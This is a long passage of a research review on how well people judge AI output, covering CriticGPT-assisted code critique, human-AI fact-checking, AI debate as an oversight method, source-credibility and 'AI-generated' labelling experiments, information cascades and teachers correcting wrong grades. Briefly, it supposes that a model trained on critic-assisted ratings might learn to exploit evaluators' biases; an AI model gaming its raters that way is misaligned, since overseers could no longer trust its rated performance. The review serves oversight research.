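The models also raised many more false problems than people did, including bugs that did not exist, though CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments mostly helped by removing bad criticisms. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they would rarely have caught a bug that CriticGPT had missed. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer false problems, and much more thorough than those of unaided contractors.

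McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers CriticGPT flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, for example, the 24% would come to 6% of the total, the same share that people found without it.

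The study also did not test whether training on ratings made with the help of critiques produces a better model. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could give evaluators new biases, and a model trained on the resulting ratings might learn to exploit those too.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. When people judged those sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%.

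Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found. Only the 280 doubtful sentences can have changed, which implies that people got about 85% of them right. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and reasoning. As they gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. These figures combine misses and false alarms, so they don't show which kind of error the help prevented.

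### Two-sided debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false argument will fail when an equally capable opponent can attack it. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, whether or not it is true.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from experiments in 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that without this advantage, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Accurate quotations give a judge who can't see the text extra information, which may account for some of the benefit Khan and colleagues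 found. These findings are compatible with the conclusion of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage".

A single adviser can make people less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. When the adviser argued against their existing beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among those who started with mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. People who saw a debate were more accurate than those with one adviser, and the advantage was largest for people with mainstream views.

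Carro and colleagues ran the newest human trial, with 507 participants and Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and adviser. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants in the debate group picked one of two statements, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among people who had a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain.

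The percentages for debate match a group of 92 people, 53 of whom ended with the right answer. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 67%, so even after the debate these judges may have been no more accurate than a coin toss. They also started about ten points below the people with an adviser. If that was partly bad luck, some of their improvement would have happened without the debate. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

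Results from the other groups make it more likely that debate helps, though perhaps by less than 16 points. Accuracy rose by 11 points among people who read a debate before a group discussion, and by about four among those who read one before a discussion with two AI models, but neither increase was statistically significant. The discussions added little, whereas combining people's separate votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

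AI judges benefited less reliably from debates than human judges did. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A developer who replaced human judges with cheaper AI ones could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

Developers might instead use only the judgments that people feel sure of. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. But that left only 27.6% of the judgments, and developers would still need a way to rate the other answers.

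## Experiments that change only the named source

To test how a named source affects people's responses, researchers give them identical text under different names, so that any difference in response comes from the name. Most readers see a source's name, such as a newspaper, a colleague or a chatbot, whereas evaluators who rate model answers often don't know which model wrote them and can judge only the text.

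### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known early experiment of this kind, run with history students at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine and whether television would close cinemas. Each article ended with the name of an author or publication, which for the submarine article was either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, about 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with about 1% for *Pravda*.

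Each article had two versions that used much the same facts but reached opposite conclusions, and each name appeared under both. Any advantage for a trusted name therefore couldn't come from a better article. The names also gave no clue to which conclusion was right, though the students could not have known that.

The students gave their opinions before reading, immediately after reading and four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, which left 122 readings of articles attributed to trusted sources and 122 of articles attributed to distrusted ones. The "net shift" below is the share of readings after which the student moved towards the article's view, minus the share after which the student moved away from it.

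| | Trusted name | Distrusted name |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Net shift after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Quiz answers right, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Quiz answers right, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

Articles under trusted names were at first more than three times as persuasive as those under distrusted names, but the difference had gone a month later. Judging by their quiz scores, students took in about as many facts from the distrusted sources as from the trusted ones, so they had not skipped those articles. They had little opportunity to skip them, because they read in class and saw the name only at the end.

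The named source also affected how students judged the argument. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the named source was trusted, compared with 51% when it was not.

Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether the trusted names made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted names made them less persuasive. Because the questions were matters of opinion or forecasts, the experiment measured persuasion, not how many false claims the students would have caught.

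### The sleeper effect

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source. Hovland and two colleagues coined the term after studying American soldiers in the Second World War. An army propaganda film affected the soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after.

The usual explanation is that people remember the argument but stop connecting it with its source, though they may still remember the source. After four weeks, 55% of Hovland and Weiss's students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it, but they may no longer have thought of it when they thought about submarines.

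The evidence for a real rise was thin, however. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the net rise was nine opinions out of 122. *The Sleeper Effect* (Capon and Hulbert, 1973) reviewed the research and concluded that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) pointed out that no study since the original army research had reported a statistically significant rise for the distrusted source alone. The studies had instead found a significant difference between a small rise for the distrusted source and a larger fall for the trusted one.

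Gillig and Greenwald also ran seven experiments, with 656 people and messages on medical topics such as penicillin and routine check-ups. Agreement with the distrusted source did not rise after 10 to 14 days, although the sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. That delay may be too short if people need longer to stop connecting a message with its source.

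Later work found the sleeper effect more reliably by identifying the conditions that favor it. Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments and found it mostly when people learned about the bad source after the message. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found the same pattern. Agreement also rose more over time when both the arguments and the information about the source had made a strong first impression, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message. People remember a good argument well once they have worked through it, and they may more easily forget a discrediting source named at the end.

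Kumkale and Albarracín distinguish this absolute sleeper effect, in which agreement with the distrusted source rises, from a relative one, in which it falls more slowly than agreement with the trusted source. The distinction matters for warnings because, if agreement rises, a reader can come to believe something she rejected when she read it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies this reasoning to "disputed" tags on fake news, since someone who later sees the article without its tag may believe it.

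*How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2016) describes a different sleeper effect, in which weak messages from credible sources become more persuasive over time.

### Using a name as evidence, or instead of reading

A reader who trusts a source's name may be reasoning well. Suppose that 2% of claims are false in one newspaper and 20% are false in another. In each paper, she notices an odd detail that is five times as common in false claims as in true ones. The odds that the first paper's claim is false rise from 2:98 to 10:98, or about 9%. For the second paper, they rise from 20:80 to 100:80, or about 56%. If she flags only the second claim, she has read both equally closely and used the name as evidence. In signal-detection terms, the name has changed her criterion but not her sensitivity.

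She might instead rely on the first paper's name and not read closely enough to notice the odd detail, in which case her sensitivity falls. Kumkale and Albarracín describe two theories of persuasion that predict when this is likely. According to both, people with little ability or motivation to think about a message rely on the credibility of its source, while people with more ability and motivation also weigh the arguments.

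These two uses of a name both lead to more misses, so counting misses alone isn't enough to tell them apart. As with the reviewer of 1,000 claims, researchers also need to count false alarms to see whether d′ has stayed the same or fallen.

An experiment could more directly separate using a name as evidence from using it to avoid reading by varying when the name appears. Everyone would judge the same mixture of true and false claims, some under a trusted name and some under a distrusted one. Half of the participants would see the name before each claim, and the other half only after they had finished reading it. Both groups could use the name as evidence, but only those who saw it first could use it to avoid reading. If trusted names lowered d′ only in that group, participants would be using them in place of reading. Recording reading time and visits to the original source would provide a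 further check.

Gillig and Greenwald replayed the message in 12 short segments and asked people to write down what they had thought when they first heard each one. Judges sorted the thoughts that rejected the message into "discounting", which dismisses an argument because of its source, and "counterarguing", which disputes the argument itself. With a distrusted source, discounting was the most common response among people who knew little about the topic, while counterarguing was the most common among those who had just heard a set of counterarguments. The named source may therefore matter most to readers who have no other way to judge the text.

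### Publisher names beside headlines

Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube have tried to help users by telling them more about who published a story. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested whether this helps people tell true headlines from false ones. They showed 12 true and 12 false headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to 562 Americans. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw the publisher's web address in small grey text, and some saw a large banner with the publisher's logo.

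Showing the publisher did not significantly change how far apart people rated the true and false headlines in accuracy, or how willing they were to share them. A second experiment, with 1,845 people, compared the grey text with the banner and again found no effect. The headlines kept their real publishers, so these experiments changed how visible the publisher's name was but did not attribute any headline to a different publisher.

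Dias and colleagues' explanation is that readers could already guess most of what the publisher's name would have told them. If a headline looks absurd, learning that it came from a fake-news site doesn't make it much less believable. The researchers asked one group of people how much they trusted the publishers and another how accurate the headlines seemed with no publisher shown. For the 24 headlines in the experiments, the correlation between trust in the publisher and how accurate the headline seemed was 0.73. It was weaker in a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 publishers, at 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another.

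A publisher's name should then matter only when people's trust in the publisher conflicts with how plausible the headline seems. In another experiment, 2,007 people rated headlines with or without the publisher's web address. Naming a distrusted publisher made plausible headlines seem less accurate, and naming a mainstream publisher made implausible headlines seem more accurate. Ratings changed little when a distrusted publisher was named with an implausible headline or a mainstream publisher with a plausible one.

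Part of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. Dias and colleagues used the same ratings from the no-publisher group to measure both a headline's plausibility and how much naming the publisher changed its rating. A headline that scored too high by chance in that group would also seem to lose more when people saw its publisher. But chance alone should also have raised the ratings of the least plausible headlines from distrusted sites, and those ratings hardly changed.

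The readers who marked down plausible headlines from distrusted sites were often wrong to do so. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 such headlines and found 65 entirely true and 34 partly or wholly false, but could not settle the other 21. If naming the publisher lowered belief in all these headlines equally, readers would reject about two more true headlines for each additional false one they rejected. Dias and colleagues conclude that emphasizing publishers could make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

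That conclusion holds for these 120 headlines, which made up 30% of those from hyperpartisan and fake-news sites. Readers also believed implausible headlines from mainstream publishers more readily when they saw the publisher's name, and many of those headlines are presumably true. Such headlines were rare in the sample, but readers need the publisher's name most when judging them. For example, a physician should believe a surprising drug warning more readily if it comes from a regulator than from an anonymous blog.

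### Labelling text as AI-generated

An "AI-generated" label is less specific than a publisher's name, which refers to one organisation whose record readers may know. The label covers everything from an invented story to a true one whose headline an editor shortened with a chatbot.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labelling headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

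People seem to have rated the headlines lower because they assumed an AI had written them entirely, with no human supervision. If true, that would be a good reason for some doubt. But a label that applies equally to true and false headlines doesn't help readers tell them apart, and mainly makes them more suspicious of both.

If most labelled items are true, most of that suspicion will fall on true items. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labelled headlines are false, and the label lowers the chance of belief by three percentage points for every headline. A reader who sees all of them will believe about 28 fewer true headlines and one or two fewer false ones, with no change in her discernment.

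Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such drop for longer texts. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was, how accurate people thought it was, or whether they would share it.

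The two results are compatible. Altay and Gilardi's effect was small, and an experiment a third of the size could easily miss it. Readers also have little to judge in a headline besides its plausibility and its label, whereas a policy message contains arguments. Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, which may have kept people from assuming that the text was carelessly automated, the assumption that made people distrust the headlines. Like Hovland and Weiss's articles, the policy messages argued for a position, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people notice a false statement.

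A reader who sees an AI label can withhold belief, but someone who has to act on the labelled text, such as a teacher given an AI-suggested grade, must also decide what to use instead.

### When the AI judges the claim

An AI can also be the named source of a verdict on someone else's claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this with 2,159 Americans in a 2023 preprint, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, which they later expanded. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One set said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each set, a control group saw only the headlines, a second group also saw ChatGPT's opinion below each one, and a third could click to see that opinion.

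DeVerna and colleagues got the opinions by asking ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave unsure answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving unsure answers on the other 13. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many of the true stories may have been too recent to be in its training data.

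ChatGPT's verdicts were still informative. A reader who disbelieved every headline it called false and believed the rest would have been right about 34 of the 40. Participants could hardly have known this, because "I don't have any information on this" does not look like a sign that a headline is true.

In practice the verdicts did not help. Discernment of belief was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's opinion than in the control group (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +0.9). This result does not establish that the verdicts did harm, but it makes a useful benefit very unlikely. Discernment in sharing hardly changed (−0.4 points).

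The averages hide some larger changes in particular kinds of headline:

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| True, called false | 4 | Belief fell by 12.8 points |
| False, unsure | 2 | Belief rose by 9.1 points, willingness to share by 9.8 |
| True, called true | 3 | Willingness to share rose by 11.1 points |

Two to four headlines are too few to show how people react to such verdicts in general. An unsure answer may also have raised belief because participants had noticed how readily ChatGPT called other headlines false, and so took the unsure answer as a sign that the headline might be true. They would often have been right, since 13 of the 15 unsure answers were about true headlines.

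A correct "true" verdict made people significantly more willing to share a headline but did not significantly raise their belief in it. Measuring only belief would have missed the effect on sharing. It would also have missed that the Polish students who doubted a dialogue about exercise were about as willing to pass it on.

People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's opinion of a headline were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false when they looked at its opinion than when they didn't. Some evidently ignored the verdicts they read. They may also have chosen to open more opinions for headlines they already believed, so the difference doesn't mean that the verdicts persuaded them the headlines were true.

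DeVerna and colleagues later added groups who saw fact checks written by a person, and these raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 for sharing. Participants were not told that a person had written the checks, so the result is not evidence that people trust human fact-checkers more than AI. The human fact checks were also always correct, began by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT had rarely confirmed. The added groups took part in 2024, a year after the others.

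A fair test of the source's name would show readers the same verdicts, some right and some wrong, but attribute them to "ChatGPT" for some readers and "a professional fact-checker" for others. It would also need a newer system, because many chatbots can now search the web and so should be unsure about recent news less often.

### One verdict shown to many people

Thousands of people on a social media platform may see the same AI verdict on a story, and each may also see how earlier users judged it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these users judge the story one after another.

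In their model a story is either true or false, with even odds at the start. Each user has a private impression that is right with probability q, and everyone sees the same AI verdict, which is right with probability α. Each piece of evidence counts according to its reliability:

L(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

A user adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the story is true:

log-odds = ±L(α) from the AI ± L(q) from her own impression + what earlier judgments reveal

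A user adds up the evidence, counting evidence that the story is true as positive and evidence that it is false as negative, and judges the story true if the total is above zero. Later users see her judgment but not her impression.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and each person's impression is right 70% of the time. L(0.85) is about 1.73 and L(0.70) is about 0.85, so the AI's verdict counts about twice as much as one person's impression. Suppose also that the AI wrongly calls a false story true. The first user suspects the story is false, but her total is 1.73 − 0.85 = 0.88, which corresponds to a 71% chance that it is true, so she sensibly judges it true.

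The second user knows that the first would have said "true" whatever her own impression was, so he learns nothing from her judgment. He makes the same calculation and also says "true", as does everyone after him. If 100 people judge the story, about 70 will privately suspect it is false, but all 100 will say it is true. Economists call this an information cascade.

Someone who sees only the judgments will be badly misled. If she treats just ten of them as independent opinions, each right 70% of the time, she will put the odds that the story is true at nearly 4,800 to 1. But the only evidence behind them is a single AI verdict, which justifies odds of less than 6 to 1.

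Users can correct a less reliable AI. If it is right only 60% of the time, L(0.60) is about 0.41, and the first user's suspicion outweighs it, so she says "false". If the second user also suspects the story, he says "false" too, and the combined evidence is then strong enough that everyone after them gives the same correct answer. But if the first user mistakenly thinks the story is true, her judgment and the AI's together outweigh any later user's doubts. With these numbers, the crowd eventually corrects 62% of the AI's errors and keeps 89% of its correct verdicts.

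So people who give an AI more weight than their own impressions accept all its verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the AI is right 85% of the time, a crowd that treated it as weak evidence would be right about as often overall as one that always followed it. The crowd would correctly judge most of the stories the AI got wrong, but misjudge about one in nine of those it got right. Accuracy suffers most when people trust a poor AI too much. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, when users gave an AI that was right only 55% of the time more weight than their own judgment, the crowd's accuracy fell from about 77% to 55%.

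Real people don't follow the rule so strictly. Lu and colleagues fitted a version of the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people judging news stories. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people's own impressions were right about 51.5%. By the formula, one AI verdict should have counted as much as about 18 impressions. On average, people who formed an impression before seeing the verdict gave the verdict about half the weight of their own impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67).

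Participants still gave the AI's verdict as much weight as the judgments of three or four earlier users, or about six when they saw the verdict before forming their own impression. When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its verdict ended up right well under half the time, compared with about 54% for groups without an AI. About 20% of participants seemed to give the AI's verdict at least as much weight as their own judgment, which is enough to set off a cascade in the model.

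These weights come from one experiment with 40 news stories. The stories were evidently hard, since in most studies people can tell true news from false much better than the participants did here. The model also assumes that people's impressions are independent. But some groups agreed on a judgment against the AI's whether the AI was right or wrong, which suggests that certain stories misled many people in the same way.

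Lu and colleagues suggest showing different users the verdicts of different AI systems, so that one system's error can't mislead everyone. In a simulated crowd of trusting and sceptical users, this raised accuracy from 85% to 99%. But the simulation assumes that the systems make mistakes independently. If training on similar text leads them to make many of the same mistakes, the gain would be much smaller.

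## Teachers correcting wrong grades labelled as AI or human

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) also varied only the named source, to test whether professionals correct an AI's mistakes as readily as a colleague's.

In the experiment, 1,339 working teachers across Greece each saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the work's five parts were correct. For about half of the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. A randomly chosen label attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

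Anyone could find the error by counting. Goulas and colleagues made it this easy so that any difference in how teachers corrected grades labelled as AI or human would reflect reluctance to overrule the source, not the difficulty of the material.

They scored each teacher by the grading fairness gap, the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who raises the harsh grade of 5 to 6.5, when the correct grade is 8, has a gap of |6.5 − 8| = 1.5, half the original three-point error. Leaving the grade at 5 gives a gap of 3, and changing it to 8 gives a gap of 0. The measure ignores direction, so a teacher who raises the grade too far, to 9.5, also has a gap of 1.5. Goulas and colleagues found similar results when they took direction into account.

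### How much the AI label added

| | Harsh 5 (fair grade 8) | Lenient 5 (fair grade 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average gap, colleague's grade | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| Average gap, algorithm's grade | 1.59 | 1.82 |
| Raw difference | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought an algorithm had assigned it. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference given in their text (0.302) divided by a baseline of 1.39. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or about 14% of that baseline.

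The adjustment corrects for chance differences between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but one may still end up with a larger share of careful graders. If that group saw the algorithm label, the raw comparison would understate the label's effect. Adjusting for teachers' subject and county raises the difference from 0.20 to 0.26. Also adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and how generously they graded an earlier exercise raises it to 0.30.

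Adjusting in this way is standard practice, but here it increased the estimated effect by half, so the result depends noticeably on the choice of adjustments. If the raw difference has about the same margin of error as the adjusted estimate of 0.26 (±0.23), its confidence interval just includes zero. It seems safest to say that the label added 0.2 to 0.3 of a point.

Teachers corrected wrong grades poorly under either label. When a harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's, the average gap from the fair grade was 46% of the three-point error, and the algorithm label raised this to 53%. Some teachers may have thought the five parts deserved unequal weight, but the results held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair grade by a point.

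Because every teacher saw a suggested grade, the experiment can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced their grades. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, included people who saw no suggestion. When shown a wrong AI answer without an explanation, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. People who saw no suggestion made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

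### Does the direction of the error matter?

Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and human labels when the grade was too lenient. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label could have had the same effect on lenient grades as it did on harsh ones.

The direction of the grading error matters only if the label affects harsh and lenient grades differently. The two effects differ by about 0.41 points, but if the estimates are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero. Goulas and colleagues report that an analysis of all the teachers together did find a significant difference. Still, the evidence that teachers defer specifically to harsh AI grades is weaker than the evidence that the label affected harsh grades at all.

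The harsh and lenient cases also differed in the quality of the student's work. Goulas and colleagues always suggested a grade of 5, which was too low for strong work and too high for weak work. Teachers may dislike lowering a weak student's grade to 2, whether AI or a human suggested the 5. A general tendency to grade generously would also bring teachers closer to the fair grade in the harsh case and keep them further from it in the lenient one. A better-controlled test would give all teachers the same work, with a fair grade of 5, and suggest a 2 to some and an 8 to others.

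*Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the study's registration, describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups. The main outcome was how close their grades would be to the first grader's. The public part of the registration does not mention comparing harsh and lenient errors, but other parts are hidden.

The results can be roughly converted to that original outcome, because a larger gap means a grade closer to the suggested 5 in both cases if teachers' grades fall between the suggested grade and the fair one. Averaged over both cases, the algorithm label brought grades about 0.1 points closer to the 5, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. So the experiment doesn't show that teachers generally defer more to an algorithm than to a colleague, although Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than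 humans* suggests in its title that they do.

### Did strictness look like competence?

After entering a grade, teachers rated whoever had suggested the 5 on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the grade. They generally rated the algorithm well below the colleague. The differences were largest when the grade was lenient, at about two points on a scale from −5 to +5.

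Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, but the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes a grader look competent, and Megalokonomou says the same in Monash University's *AI blind spot*. The algorithm still scored lower, so if perceived ability were all that mattered, teachers should have deferred to it less than to the colleague.

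The main statistical support for the explanation is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through a perception such as ability:

indirect effect = (effect of the label on perceived ability) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

For harsh grades, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.218, which Goulas and colleagues describe as 73% of the total effect of 0.300. The indirect effect through perceived responsibility was 0.143, or about 47% of the total. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the perceptions overlap.

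The positive indirect effect through perceived ability is also hard to reconcile with the ratings. Goulas and colleagues say that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability, which was in turn associated with a larger gap. But they also say that teachers rated the algorithm's ability lower than the colleague's in both cases, which makes the first association negative. The indirect effect is the product of the two associations, so it can then be positive only if the second is also negative. This would mean that teachers who thought less of the grader left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of deferring to a machine because it seems competent. The adjustments could in principle reverse the sign of the first association, but random assignment makes a large reversal unlikely.

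Even if the signs agreed, the cause would be unclear because teachers were asked about their perceptions after grading. Goulas and colleagues chose this order so that the questions couldn't influence the grades, which protects the main result. But as Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to rate the grader well. Someone who hurried through the survey might also leave the 5 unchanged and give middling ratings to everything. Only the label was random, so the analysis can show that perceptions and grades were correlated, but not that the perceptions changed the grades. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and propose experiments that vary what people know about the grader's past accuracy.

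Other explanations fit the main result too. A 5 beside four correct answers looks like a slip if a colleague gave it, but a teacher might assume that an algorithm was following a rule that gave the wrong answer extra weight. Teachers may also expect software to add correctly and so not count for themselves. Or they may count, get 8, and feel less responsible for a harsh grade because a machine suggested it. Each explanation places the failure at a different step between suspecting an error and acting on it, and we can't tell from a single grade which one is right. It would help to record whether teachers looked at the list, and to ask some of them to count the correct answers before grading.

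### Which teachers responded most to the label

For harsh grades, the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The increase was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident in their technological skills.

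A significant effect in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues urge caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Monash University says that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The figures don't show this, because they compare each group's response to an algorithm with its response to a colleague. Younger teachers might have corrected the algorithm as well as older teachers did but corrected their colleagues better.

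*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested 2,784 people reviewing AI suggestions and found that their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than demographic characteristics did. This is a reason not to choose reviewers by age or education.

### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

At the end of the survey, the teachers were neutral or negative about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 on their willingness to let it grade and −1.33 on whether this would be ethical. Yet 48% used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons.

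In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." The averages alone can't show this, because the teachers who distrusted AI may not have been the ones who left its grades in place. A more direct test would compare the label's effect on trusting and distrustful teachers, preferably with attitudes measured before the grading.

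About three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations about AI grading raised moral concerns, such as whether a machine would take a student's illness or family situation into account. A teacher might object to AI grading on these grounds and still trust software to score five answers. The exercise gave no details about the student's life, so these concerns gave teachers little reason to change the grade.

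### Physicians given the same advice under two labels

Radiologists also rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but they didn't rely on it less. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

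The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. Each physician got wrong advice on two cases, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both. Two such cases per physician are too few to rule out a small effect of the label, like the one on teachers' grades. Still, the result suggests that wrong advice affects diagnoses much more than its apparent source does.

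Professionals don't consistently rate AI advice lower, either. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labelled as AI more highly than advice labelled as human. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the AI label made physicians miss more errors.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues that labelled advice as "human" or "AI", and finds that people changed their beliefs by similar amounts under either label. It also warns that AI-like advice with a human label seems to come from an unusual person, which may distort how people respond. Goulas and colleagues tried to avoid this by designing plausible human errors with educators' help and checking that ChatGPT-4o made similar ones.

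No replication of the teacher experiment or published reply to it seems to have appeared by October 2026. The researchers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, have registered a follow-up with about 1,500 teachers, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), but have not posted results. It compares teachers who see no suggested grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short explanation. Some of the AI grades are right and some wrong, so the study can test whether teachers reject the wrong ones more often. No group sees a colleague's grade, so it can't repeat the comparison between AI and human labels.

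### From wrong grades to false sentences

Because every suggested grade was wrong, the original experiment can't separate teachers' ability to tell wrong grades from right ones (sensitivity) from their general tendency to accept or reject grades (criterion). *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study, tested clinicians, mostly nurses, on both right and wrong AI recommendations. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations and did not accept 112 of 680 correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 and a criterion (c) of about 0.5.

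The teachers also knew where to look, unlike a physician checking an AI-drafted reply. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about the last step, when someone who could easily see an error corrects only part of it. It doesn't show how often people would find an error in a page of prose. A single hypothetical grade also doesn't show what teachers would do with forty scripts from real students, when they might be more tired but also care more about the result.

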